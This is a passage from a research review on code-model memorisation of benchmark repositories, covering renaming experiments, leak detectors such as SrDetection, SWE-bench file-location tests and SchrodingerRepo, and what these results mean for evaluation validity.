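Here c is the score on the original task and r is the score on the renamed one. The second bracket measures how much harder the new names make a task when memory of that task cannot help. Subtracting it leaves the part of the drop in score that comes from memory.

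Besides grading the specifications that the models wrote, Bisharat and colleagues measured how probable each copy found the correct one. Their measure is the average log-probability per token, which is the loss with its sign reversed. This is how much each score gained from training on the task:

| Score | Gain with original names | Gain with new names |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications that behave correctly | 7.6 points | 4.2 points |
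| Log-probability, all tokens | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Log-probability, only tokens outside the renamed identifiers | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Renaming removed about half of the overall gain in log-probability. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the new names are not part of the memorised text. Tokens outside the renamed identifiers, such as keywords and operators, are a fairer test. They became harder to predict, as expected under the retrieval-key hypothesis, but kept more than three quarters of their gain. In this experiment, names were one of several cues that helped the model recall memorised code.

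The results also support the rival explanation. Renaming lowered the Qwen copy's correctness by 4.9 points on tasks it had never seen. The drop due to memory was 3.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 7.3), which is not clearly distinguishable from zero. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, lost only 1.3 points on unseen tasks, and the true effect could also be zero.

These results may overstate how much a model would recall in a recognition test. The English descriptions kept 91% of the relevant ordinary words after renaming, and the models had trained on each specification together with its description, so the description could have served as a key. A model shown only stripped code would have no such help. However, the light fine-tuning that Bisharat and colleagues used may leave a weaker memory than full training does, which would make the results understate recall.

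The researchers also found a third reason why scores fall after renaming, unrelated to the model's memory or understanding. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications that passed 28% of the time on the original tasks and 18% on the renamed ones. But most of the tests required names that the task never mentioned, like the Django test that required a parameter called `edit_only`, and a model can guess a conventional name but not a random string. When the researchers graded only behaviour, on the 90 tasks where this was possible, the fall was only about three points, from 38.4% to 35.3%, and GPT-5 showed no fall.

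### Renamed copies as a leak detector

If a model predicts code better under its original names than under new ones, a detector can use the difference as a sign of leakage. *SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes ten renamed versions of each benchmark sample and flags the sample as leaked if the original has a lower perplexity than every renamed version. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

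In one example, a function called `shipWithinDays` has a perplexity of 1.71, while the ten renamed versions, including one that calls it `getMinimumDaysForShipping`, range from 2.03 to 2.76. Methods that compare a score with a fixed threshold missed this sample, although the model had trained on it. SrDetection caught it because the renamed versions show how predictable the function would be without its familiar wording.

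To test the method, Li and colleagues trained two models further on half of a set of programming problems. They measured detection with F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed leaks and false alarms. For Qwen2.5-7B, F1 was 75 after one pass through the data, 88.5 after three and 90.5 after five. Perplexity with a fixed threshold scored about 34, because it put nearly every sample in the same class.

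The rival explanation also applies to this method, because a programmer's own names may fit the code better than ten substitutes, making the original the easiest version even for a model that has never seen it. Before training, Li and colleagues removed every sample whose original was already easier than all its variants, to exclude code that the models might have already seen. This also removed the samples most likely to cause false alarms, so the test set hides the weakness.

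The SrDetection survey of public models suggests that false alarms are common. A version of SrDetection that needs only a model's output, not its probabilities, flagged 50% of the tasks in the benchmark BigCodeBench as leaked to Code Llama 7B. If names made no difference, the original would come first among 11 versions about 9% of the time. Meta released Code Llama in August 2023 and BigCodeBench came out in June 2024, so the model cannot have trained on the benchmark's tasks, though it may have seen similar code.

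In *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) make what looks like the opposite assumption. They expect a model to keep completing a memorised program in the same way after small changes, such as a renamed variable or an added loop that never runs, and its completions to vary more for a program it has not seen. Their detector outperformed earlier ones on several models.

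The two findings are compatible because the changes differ so much in size. Jiang and colleagues typically rename by adding a random number to the old name, so `total` might become `total_4080`. The original word is still visible, and so are most of the other names. A model can apparently recall a program when a few of its names are altered, but that is only weak evidence about what happens when an evaluator replaces all of them.

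### Removing the documentation instead

Some benchmark designers try to limit recall by removing the explanations and keeping the names. In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) deleted the comments, docstrings and documentation files from ten Python repositories, including Django. They then asked four models questions about how the code works. Each model answered once without the repository, once with the stripped version and once with the full version. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 to 1.

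| Questions | No repository | Code without documentation | Full repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 answerable from the code | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 100 that depend on documentation | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Scores of 0.50 and 0.63 without any code suggest that the models had memorised a good deal about these projects, although sensible guesses can also earn marks. The names in the questions could prompt recall. One question is about where `ipartfrac` is called and how its data flows through `migcdex`, `igcdex` and `gcdext`, all names from the mathematics library SymPy.

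Deleting the documentation made almost no difference to results on the 528 questions, but Zhang and colleagues had chosen questions that could be answered from the code alone. Because every identifier was still in place, a model could combine what it read in the files with whatever the names helped it recall. The benchmark cannot separate reading from recall, and Zhang and colleagues leave the obvious next experiment, replacing the identifiers with meaningless strings, to future work.

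## Can a model name a project whose identifiers are gone?

Claim 2 is that a model that memorised a project can name it from the stripped code. A search of research preprints found no experiment that tested this directly by asking a model to name the source of stripped code from well-known repositories. A company report or blog post may describe one, but for now the evidence on Claim 2 is indirect.

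Several experiments come close to testing whether a model can name a project without its identifiers. Chen and colleagues renamed whole repositories, but asked models to fix bugs in them rather than name them. Hu and colleagues asked detectors to identify a repository's source, but supplied 20 candidates and had changed far more than the names. Choi and colleagues gave language models reference files by each candidate author and let them answer that none matched, help that models would not get in a recognition test.

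### Clues that renaming leaves behind

Much of what renaming leaves in place could still lead to the project, as these examples from Django show:

| Clue | Example in Django | How it could lead to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to outside libraries | `asgiref` and `sqlparse`, along with drivers for PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle | Few other projects use this combination |
| Text strings | `"DJANGO_SETTINGS_MODULE"`, an environment variable | It contains the name |
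| Error messages | "Apps aren't loaded yet." | Users have quoted it in many questions online |
| Constants | 390,000 rounds of password hashing in version 4.1, 600,000 in 4.2 | The number can indicate the release as well as the project |
| Test data | Authors called Adrian Holovaty and Jacob Kaplan-Moss | Both were early developers of Django |
| File structure | About a hundred neighbouring folders with nearly the same contents, one for each language | The shape is unusual, even without folder names |
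| Order of definitions | Classes for the web status codes 302, 301, 304, 400, 404, 403 and 405, in that order | Another project would probably order them differently |
| Licence text | A clause about the use of "the name of Django" | It contains the name |
| Comment style | Ticket numbers in brackets, such as (#20760) | A five-digit number suggests an old project with a public bug tracker |

How strongly a correct answer suggests memorisation depends on the clue. The licence and the environment variable contain the word "Django", so a model could copy the answer without having memorised anything. The error message doesn't contain the name, but a model could have learned the message from a forum post instead of the repository. The order of the status codes may be the hardest clue to use, but hardly anyone discusses it, so a model that recognised it would probably have learned it from the file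 itself.

Names can also remain inside text strings. Django creates some methods at runtime and names them using the template `get_%s_display`, which a tool that changed only identifiers would miss. Chen and colleagues' system changes it to `render_%s_label` in one example. *More Context, Mixed Results*, which tests how well models restore removed names, used three renaming tools, at least two of which also updated class names inside strings. The researchers also withheld configuration files from the models because those files might still have contained original names.

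Savenkov's tool also anonymises a repository's version history, including email addresses and the messages programmers attach to their changes. It relies on the company for a list of project codenames, presumably because no general tool could tell a codename from an ordinary word.

Some words, such as the names of commands, options and output fields, have to stay because users or other programs depend on them. Such words accounted for much of the resemblance that remained even after agents rebuilt whole repositories for Hu and colleagues. In the median case, 53% of the similarity in word counts between a rewrite and its source came from words in the description of the behaviour the rewrite had to reproduce.

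"Identifiers removed" can therefore describe very different tests:

| What the evaluator removes | What a model can still use |
|---|---|
| Identifiers only | Every clue in the table above |
| Identifiers, comments, licence text and strings | Outside libraries, numbers, structure and order |
| All of these, plus library names and numbers | Structure and order |
| All of these, with the code also reordered and rewritten | Very little that is specific to the project |

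A benchmark designer cannot go far down this list, because the program has to keep working. Chen and colleagues reorder functions and classes, but only within an unbroken run of definitions where none needs an earlier one, and only in files that the real fix changes. In a recognition test, the model only has to name the project, so the code doesn't need to run and the evaluator can remove imports and strings that a benchmark has to keep.

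The replacement names can matter too. *CLARC* (2026) tests how well models search for C and C++ code. Every model did worse when neutral placeholders replaced the identifiers, and worse still with random names. The researchers suspect that the placeholders hurt less because their prefixes still showed which names were functions and which were variables.

### Restoring the original names

A model might also work out some of the original identifiers first, then use them to name the project. *More Context, Mixed Results*, from November 2026, measured the first step on code from 51 Java projects. The researchers compiled each project, scrambled the names of its classes, methods and fields (variables that belong to a class or object), and converted the result back into readable Java. This removed the comments but left most text strings and the names of outside libraries.

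Three models then tried to restore the names in about 176,000 scrambled methods. The researchers told the models which names to restore and whether each was the name of a class, method or field. They also varied how much of the surrounding code the models saw, which was scrambled in the same way. The table shows the percentage of names each model restored exactly.

| Code shown | Qwen3-30B | OLMo 3.1 32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
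|---|---|---|---|
| The method alone | 5.7 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| Method and outline of its class | 7.5 | 6.3 | 13.5 |
| Method and whole class | 8.4 | 6.5 | 15.8 |
| Whole class, plus methods that call it or that it calls | 8.4 | 6.5 | 16.4 |
| Method and related code found by an automatic search | 5.8 | 5.5 | 14.3 |
| Method and one or two items that the model asked for | 5.9 | 5.3 | 12.1 |

The best combination restored only about one name in six. DeepSeek improved considerably when given the rest of the class, but OLMo hardly improved once it had the outline. For DeepSeek, searching the whole repository worked no better than providing the code next to the method.

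The models also did worst on some of the names most useful for identifying a project. With the automatic search, DeepSeek restored 33% of field names exactly, but only 10% of method names and 13% of class names. A field often has an ordinary name that a reader can guess from how the code uses it. A class name is more likely to describe something peculiar to the project, which makes it better evidence of the source but harder to guess.

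Exact matching is a strict standard. In one example, Qwen restored three of five names in a short method, including `isReadable`, but guessed `getResource` for `getURL` and `logger` for `log`. Those substitutes are almost as good for understanding the code, but the exact names matter more for finding the project.

A model that recovers names poorly may still understand the code. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate short functions from four languages into Python, before and after disguising the functions in five ways, two of which replaced names. GPT-4.1's success rate fell only from 92.9% to 90.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 88.3% to 90.5%. The functions were versions of well-known programming exercises, so the models may have seen the answers. Still, a model can often work out what stripped code does,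 and it might then name the most famous project that does the same job. That would be a guess based on the code's purpose, not recognition of the project.

### Recent projects and old code

To limit recall, *More Context, Mixed Results* started with 867 repositories created between August 2025 and June 2026, after Qwen and OLMo were trained. It excluded any that seemed to be copies of older projects or had an older history.

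OLMo's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could also search it. They found no complete files from the 51 projects, but they did find some individual methods. A method counted as a match if it had at least 50 tokens and appeared in fewer than 100 training documents, which kept common boilerplate from counting. For each renaming tool, they excluded 188 to 249 of roughly 58,000 methods. They couldn't check Qwen or DeepSeek this way. DeepSeek's model came out in July 2026, after the projects existed, so some of its lead may come from having been trained on their code.

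Testing a model on recently created repositories does not rule out memorisation, because new repositories can contain old code. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models on 580 repositories from the last three months of 2023, nearly all of them newer than the models' training data. About 15% showed strong signs of memorisation, though the statistical threshold would flag about 5% by chance, so the excess is closer to 10%. One repository flagged for all three models is a collection of Java teaching projects, and a similar project with the same name had been on GitHub since 2018.

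The `isReadable` example may have the same problem. The method closely resembles one in older versions of Spring, a popular Java framework, and still calls Spring's `ResourceUtils`. Qwen could have inferred the name from the code, which checks whether a file can be read, or memorised it during training.

For comparison, the researchers ran Anti-ProGuard, an older tool that compares scrambled code with a database of known programs and copies the names from a match. With 1,684 Android apps in its database, it restored no names exactly. A method that depends entirely on familiar code should fail on new projects, so this result suggests that the selection worked reasonably well.

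The 16% figure is therefore mainly an estimate of how often a model can guess names in an unfamiliar project. A model that had memorised the project might do much better, but this experiment cannot measure how much better. A smaller test has the same limitation. When the researchers encrypted the text strings in 100 methods, Qwen and OLMo restored names about as well as before, but scrambling the order of execution made them slightly worse. Text strings such as error messages can help a model recognise a project only if it was trained on that project, and these projects were new.

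### From one name to the project

A model that restored `user`, `username` and `password` in Django's `authenticate` function would understand the function better but still couldn't tell where it came from, because thousands of projects use those words. Restoring `get_by_natural_key` would be much more informative, since that name points to Django or to something built with it. One correct guess could also make the next one easier. If names act as "access keys" to memorised code, as Le and colleagues suggest, restoring `_default_manager` might be enough for the model to recall the rest of the line.

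A longer sample gives a model more chances. Suppose that a file contains k distinctive names, any of which would identify the project, and that a model restores each of them with probability p. If the guesses were independent, the chance of restoring at least one would be:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With ten distinctive names and a 13% chance of restoring each, about DeepSeek's rate for class names, a model would have a 75% chance of restoring at least one. The real chance could be lower, because distinctive names are harder to restore than average ones and a model that misinterprets a file will tend to get several names wrong. It could be higher for a memorised project.

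The model must also pick out the correct guess. If it proposes ten names and nine are wrong, some of the wrong ones may point to other projects. A mistaken restoration can also do harm, as Wen and colleagues found when they had each model restore the disguised code before translating it. For GPT-4.1, this step fixed 69.8% of the translations that the disguise had broken, but it broke 8.4% of those that had worked without restoration.

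Some evaluators treat the return of a project's original names as a sign of memorisation. *DatalogBench* (2026) has models write programs in Datalog, a language for querying data, using new names for the data. It then searches the answers for names that appeared in the original program but not in the task. Of the 1,831 matches, 1,227 were words that the benchmark's own solutions also use, so they were weak evidence of recall. The search would also miss a model that reproduced the original program's structure under the new names. A recognition test could include the same check, but only an unusual name would be strong evidence. If a model replaces `f2` with `get_by_natural_key`, it has probably recognised the code even if it never mentions Django.

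### Asking a model who wrote the code

Code can contain plenty of evidence about its source that a model doesn't use when asked about that source. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) reports a clear case. It tests whether language models recognise their own code, or code by another model whose name they are given.

Classifiers trained for this purpose do well. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, trained one on C programs written by different language models. It identified the right model out of five 95.4% of the time, and distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o 97.6% of the time. Like the classifiers that identify human programmers, it was trained on labelled examples, whereas Barkhordar and Thapa gave their models no examples.

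They first had five models solve short Python exercises. Each model then saw one solution at a time and said whether it had written it. Two thirds of the solutions came from other models, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 66.7% of the time. To correct for this, Barkhordar and Thapa used balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × [P(yes | own code) + P(no | other code)]

Always answering "no" scores 50% on this measure, the same as guessing. Across five models and three sets of exercises, scores ranged from 49% to 58%. GPT-5 never identified a solution as its own in 1,668 attempts, and sometimes replied that it could not know. In a recognition test, a model that tends to avoid definite answers may likewise decline to name a project even when it has some evidence.

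Models seemed to do better when shown two solutions and asked to pick their own. GPT-5 chose correctly 81.9% of the time against Grok 4 Fast. But GPT-5 writes longer solutions with more documentation, and always choosing the longer one would have been right 97.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, whose solutions are short, picked GPT-5's work as its own in about 70% of their pairs. Most of the models apparently picked whichever solution was longer and better documented.

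Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and type annotations, standardised the layout, and renamed local variables and parameters. They kept the main function names, outside libraries and text strings, including error messages. The programs still passed the same tests. The table shows how often each model picked its own solution before and after these changes. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and opponent | Original code | Treated code | Best simple rule on treated code |
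|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 45.2% | 85.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 against GPT-5 | 31.5% | 35.3% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash against GPT-5 | 50.0% | 45.3% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-5 | 30.5% | 56.5% | 85.9% |

The simple rules, such as choosing the longer or shorter solution, still worked, so the treatment had left obvious differences in the code. A trained classifier that counted short runs of characters distinguished GPT-5's treated solutions from those of other models 93% to 96% of the time. The language models did no better than guessing on most of the same material, though the samples are too small to rule out accuracy several points above chance.

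In another task, a model saw two solutions, was told which two models had written them, and had to pick the one written by a particular model. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to tell the work of Claude Opus 4.6 from that of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it was right only 7.8% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so it could clearly tell the two styles apart but matched them to the wrong names. It attributed the documented solutions to Claude, which would have worked for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Opus 4.6 hardly ever wrote documentation for these exercises. After the treatment, GPT-5.3-Codex was right 39.2% of the time. A model could likewise notice that a stripped file has an unusual style and still connect it with the wrong project, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model missed the style.

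This is the best evidence so far that Claim 1 can hold while something like Claim 2 fails, because the information is in the code but asking a model for the name doesn't elicit it. However, projects may be easier to recognise than models. Django's code appears next to Django's name in the repository, in copies and in tutorials, whereas a model may have seen little code labelled as its own. The five models' solutions were also very short, averaging between 7 and 20 lines. In some pairings, about a third of the pairs became identical after the treatment, so no method could have told those apart. Of the five models that tried to identify their own work, only GPT-5 was a flagship model.

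Experiments on ordinary text have tested more directly whether models can restore a hidden name. In *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus hid people's names in Wikipedia articles and asked language models who the articles were about. They ran a similar test on Swiss court rulings, which the court had published without the parties' names. The models often named the people in the Wikipedia articles but struggled with the rulings. Django code with its identifiers removed is more like the articles, because a model has probably trained on a version that includes the name, whereas it may never have seen the names that belong in a ruling. But removing identifiers takes away most of the words that describe what the code is about, while a masked article keeps the dates, places and achievements that appear beside the person's name in many other texts. Deleting only the word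 "Django" from the repository would be a closer equivalent.

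## Using a memorised project without naming it

An evaluator who trusts a benchmark score because the model cannot name the stripped project relies on Claim 3, that a model gains nothing from a memorised project it cannot name. The claim is false if, for example, a model repairs the stripped `authenticate` function from memory without being able to name Django as its source.

### Four abilities that memorisation can give a model

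A model that has memorised a project may be able to do several different things with it:

| Ability | What it would mean for the `authenticate` bug | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the project | Answering "Django" | A link between the code and the name |
| Locating the file | Answering `django/contrib/auth/backends.py` | A link between the subject of the issue and a path |
| Reproducing code | Writing the repaired function word for word | The sequence of tokens |
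| Solving the task | Passing the hidden tests, perhaps in fewer steps | Memory, skill or both |

A model can reproduce code without naming its source because it predicts each token from the tokens before it, and those need not include the project's name. The name may also have rarely appeared in the training data if the developer left out repository names, which datasets like Hugging Face's store separately from the code.

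A model can also recognise a project without having memorised its code. It might recognise Django from an error message that it learned from a forum post, yet be unable to write a line of the file that produces the message. It might have learned a file's path from documentation or from import lines in the code of websites built with Django. A skilled model can also fix a bug in a project it has never seen.

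Researchers have measured locating, reproducing and solving in some detail, but they have generally not checked first whether the model could name the project. Most of this work is therefore only indirect evidence about Claim 3.

### Finding the faulty file without seeing the repository

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a repository's name and the text of an issue, but no code or file list. Each model had to name one file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the real fix. The repositories behind SWE-bench Verified averaged about 760 Python files, so a random guess would almost never succeed.

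OpenAI's o3 did best, giving a correct path for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. To find out how much of this was general skill, Liang and colleagues repeated the test on 200 other tasks from the original SWE-bench, 217 mostly newer issues from the same repositories, and 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. They report a top accuracy of 53% on the other projects, although their chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

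An obvious objection is that issues often mention file names. A user who reports a crash may paste in an error report that lists the path of every file involved, and the model could simply copy one. Liang and colleagues found such hints in 27% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. They therefore recalculated the results using only issues that contained no file path or import statement. These are the averages for the ten models, worked out from the values in their charts:

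| Tasks | All issues | Issues without a path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other tasks from SWE-bench | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Other popular Python projects | 50.4% | 37.4% |

Accuracy fell everywhere, but the gap between SWE-bench Verified and the other projects grew from 17 points to 21. Copied paths therefore don't explain the gap.

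An issue can still reveal which file needs fixing without naming it. One of the scikit-learn issues concerns the class `RidgeClassifierCV`, and anyone familiar with the library would look among the linear models. A model that does the same is using memorised information about the project, but it need not have memorised this issue or its fix.

Liang and colleagues think that the models memorised individual tasks and were also biased towards the repositories in SWE-bench. The averages support task memorisation more than repository bias. Models did no better on newer issues from the SWE-bench repositories than on issues from other projects, though familiarity with a repository should have helped with both old and new issues. The comparison is imperfect because newer issues may concern files that did not exist when the models were trained.

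A follow-up, *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025), found what looks like a much larger gap. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet named every file in the fix for 65% and 63% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but for only 8% to 19% of those in two other collections, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench.

However, naming every file is harder when a fix touches several, and the collections may differ in how often that happens. When one correct file was enough, the models succeeded on 71% to 73% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 30% to 45% of those in the other collections. The gap is still large, but closer to twofold than sixfold.

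Prathifkumar and colleagues also ran the test with a list of all the repository's files. The models then named at least one correct file for 82% to 84% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and did equally well on SWE-rebench issues from January 2025. They did worse on BeetleBox and on issues from September 2025. For the January issues, at least, the models could pick out a relevant file when given the list, whereas they had apparently already memorised many of the paths in SWE-bench Verified.

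### Writing the code from memory

To test reproduction, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked models to write them, given the rest of the file, the issue and the functions' names. The score was the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also occurred in the real code.

Claude 4 Opus scored 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories, and 13.9% on the other popular projects. Any two correct versions of a function will share some sequences, so the differences between these scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

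Locating a file and reproducing its contents turned out to be quite separate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini each named a correct file for 68% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but when they rewrote the missing functions, Claude scored 18.5% and o3-mini only 3.6%. An evaluator who looked only for copied text would conclude that o3-mini remembered almost nothing about these projects. (It may also have remembered some of the code and written its own version.)

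In another test, the models saw only the lines before a passage that the fix had changed, and had to continue the code. They received no issue and no indication that anything was wrong. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in between 11.7% (o3-mini) and 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of the tasks. They could do this without working out which project the code belonged to.

This resembles the situation in Claim 3, but the code kept its original identifiers, and some of the lines shown to the model may have named the project. The percentages probably also overstate recall, because some fixes change only a line or two, which a good programmer might guess. Liang and colleagues did not repeat the test on projects that the models could not have seen.

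### Copying without succeeding, and succeeding without copying

If memorisation helps a model mainly by letting it copy, the model should succeed most on the tasks where it copies most. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 186 tasks, each drawn from a public GitHub repository. For each task, 13 models had to build a working program from a written specification and an empty folder, without internet access. A program succeeded only if it passed every hidden test.

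To measure copying, Ding and colleagues used 12-gram containment:

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

G₁₂ is the collection of all runs of 12 consecutive tokens in the model's code, and R₁₂ is the same collection for the original repository. A run of 12 tokens is slightly longer than the line `user = UserModel._default_manager.get_by_natural_key(username)`. If the model's code contains 5,000 such runs and 4,000 of them match runs in the original, containment is 80%.

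Three Claude models copied far more than the rest. The table compares them with a GPT model that copied little. The last column shows how much more often each model succeeded on tasks with containment above 50% than on its other tasks.

| Model | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Overall success | Difference in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 65.3% | −0.6 points |
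| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 67.7% | +9.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 51.9% | +5.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4% | 0 | 61.2% | none to compare |

These models sometimes wrote a program that consisted almost entirely of the original's text, without being shown any of it. But high containment did not guarantee success, possibly because containment measures how much of the model's program comes from the original, not how much of the original the model reproduced. The models' programs were generally much shorter than the originals, so a program could be almost all copied code and still lack a feature that the tests required.

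The results leave open whether copying helps. With 25 tasks in the high-containment group and a success rate of about two thirds, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. The 9.6-point gain could be chance, but a true gain of 20 points would also fit the data. The tasks where models copied code may also have been harder or easier than the others.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61% of the tasks and never exceeded 14.4% containment, so a model can succeed without copying. Similarly, when Raghavendra and colleagues asked models to write tests for existing code, successful answers shared only about a tenth of their added lines with the reference solution. But low overlap is weak evidence that a model remembered nothing. Changing one variable name breaks every 12-token run that contains it, so a model that recalled a function and renamed its variables would receive a low score.

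Bisharat and colleagues compared, for each task, whether the model reproduced the original file with whether it succeeded, using published files in the specification language TLA+. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 the first 40% of each file, with its repository and path, and asked for the rest. For 46 of the 111 files, the answer contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the real file. But the answers for 25 renamed copies, which no model can have seen, also contained a match that long, so standard phrases must account for many of the matches.

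If the model had been solving those 46 tasks from memory, renaming should have lowered its success rate more on them than on the other 65. The rate fell by 8.7 points on the 46 and 11.1 points on the others, a difference that could easily be chance. This is weak evidence either way, because most of the fall came from tests that required names the model had never been given.

### SchrodingerRepo hides the familiar project

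Chen and colleagues' renaming system, SchrodingerRepo, bears more directly on Claim 3, because models had to solve tasks in projects that no longer looked familiar. Chen and colleagues first ran a recall experiment, in which experts sorted each model's answers into four grades: nothing specific to the task, the affected files or functions, the logic of the repair, and actual lines of the fix or details of its tests.

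At least 65% of tasks showed some leakage, while as few as 18% reached the highest grade, so models evidently remembered something about a fix much more often than they remembered its text. Each prompt contained the task's ID, which begins with the project's name, so this experiment measured recall when the models had been given the name.

SchrodingerRepo then changes a task at four levels:

1. **The issue.** A language model rewords the issue, and a second one checks that no requirement has disappeared.
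2. **The names.** The system renames the files, folders, classes, functions and other names that belong to the repository.
3. **The order.** It shuffles functions and classes wherever none of them needs to come before another.
4. **The code.** An agent rewrites the code around the fault so that it looks different but behaves the same, including the bug.

Renaming at level 2 preserves outside libraries and Python's own vocabulary. It also preserves naming conventions, such as capitalising each part of a class name, and the nesting of folders. Names that shared a part before the change still share one afterwards.

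Chen and colleagues applied level 3 only to files that the real fix changes and level 4 only to code near the fix, because reordering and rewriting every file would have been expensive. The rest of the repository kept its original order and structure. Small effects at these levels therefore do not show that models make little use of a project's structure, since a model could still have recognised Django from the many files that only level 2 had changed.

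The models worked as agents that could search, read, edit and run the code, with a limit of 250 actions per task. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks they solved.

| Model | Original | New issue text | New names | New order | New code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
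| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

Together, the four changes lowered the models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest effect of the four, and it accounted for DeepSeek's entire drop. Gemini's drop of 14.4 points is not comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

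The agents also took many more actions. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 to 100, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 11 to 20. For these two models, more than 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the repository, and fewer than 20% were for editing and testing. This fits the file-naming experiments, in which models often seemed able to predict where a fix belonged.

In one Django task, for example, the method that Django automatically creates to display a field's value overwrote a method of the same name that the user had written. With the original names, an agent such as DeepSeek could search for `get_.*_display` in the folder `django/db/models/`, and the agent in this example did so almost immediately. It found the faulty line and identified the fix, which was to check whether the method already existed.

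In the renamed repository, that folder was called `storage_engine/object_models/` and the method's template was `render_%s_label`. The agent searched the whole repository, read related code and tests, and set up a small example to reproduce the bug. It submitted the same fix, but needed 217 actions instead of 37. The limit was 250 actions, so a slightly longer search would have failed. A model might therefore still solve some of the lost tasks if it were allowed more actions.

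### Nineteen solved tasks, before and after

The rival explanation, that new names simply make code harder to read, could also account for these results. It is especially plausible because SchrodingerRepo uses meaningful words from other subjects, and such names reduced accuracy in the experiments on short programs. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on 110 held-out tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, the model they used. Only the tasks had to be new, and some of the repositories are old and widely used. If the changes made code harder to read, the model should have solved fewer of these tasks too.

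It solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both before and after the changes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the changes remove familiar clues without making the tasks intrinsically harder.

The size of the expected drop shows how much weight this result can bear. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 of its 46.8 points, or 24% of its successes. If the changes had done the same damage to the new tasks, it would have lost:

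19 × 0.24 ≈ 4.6 tasks

In the control, the expected loss was therefore four or five tasks, but the observed loss was none. The strength of this evidence against the rival explanation depends on how many individual tasks changed from success to failure or back, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

Suppose first that the model solved the same 19 tasks both times. If each task had a 24% chance of failing after the changes, the probability that none would fail is 0.76¹⁹, or about 0.5%, so this result would be strong evidence against the rival explanation.

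But agents often solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If the model stopped solving four of its original 19 tasks and started solving four others, the net change would have a standard error of √8, or about 2.8 tasks. The 95% range would be roughly five or six tasks either way, which includes the predicted loss.

Averaging several runs would reduce this uncertainty. Chen and colleagues say they averaged their results over three differently renamed versions of each task, but almost all their success rates on SWE-bench Verified correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 500 or 300. Averages of three runs would seldom do that, so the uncertainty may be that of single runs.

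A smaller effect would be even harder to detect. If unfamiliar names made the model fail on a tenth of the tasks it could otherwise solve, it would lose only about two out of 19. The few new tasks the model solved may also have been unusually easy, with an issue that explained where to look, so that names mattered less.

The number of actions is better evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, the changes increased GPT-5.4-mini's average by 76%, from 11.3 to 19.8 actions. On the new tasks, the increase was only 8%, from 15.8 to 17.1. This measure uses all 110 tasks rather than just the 19 successes. The difference suggests that the model normally explores unfamiliar repositories at some length but takes shortcuts in familiar ones unless they are renamed. Chen and colleagues also report that the increase on the new tasks was larger in old, widely used repositories, which the model was more likely to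 have seen in training. However, the two sets of tasks differ in other ways, and the researchers give no margin of error for the control.

The control thus favours memory as an explanation, but unfamiliar names may also have made the code harder to read. Bisharat and colleagues found that such names hindered a Qwen model on tasks it had never trained on. There was no control for DeepSeek, GPT-5.1 or Gemini. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, models answered questions about three public repositories. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 after all four changes, while DeepSeek's hardly moved. The models may have known these repositories, so this test cannot separate memory from readability either.

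### What a model keeps after the names are gone

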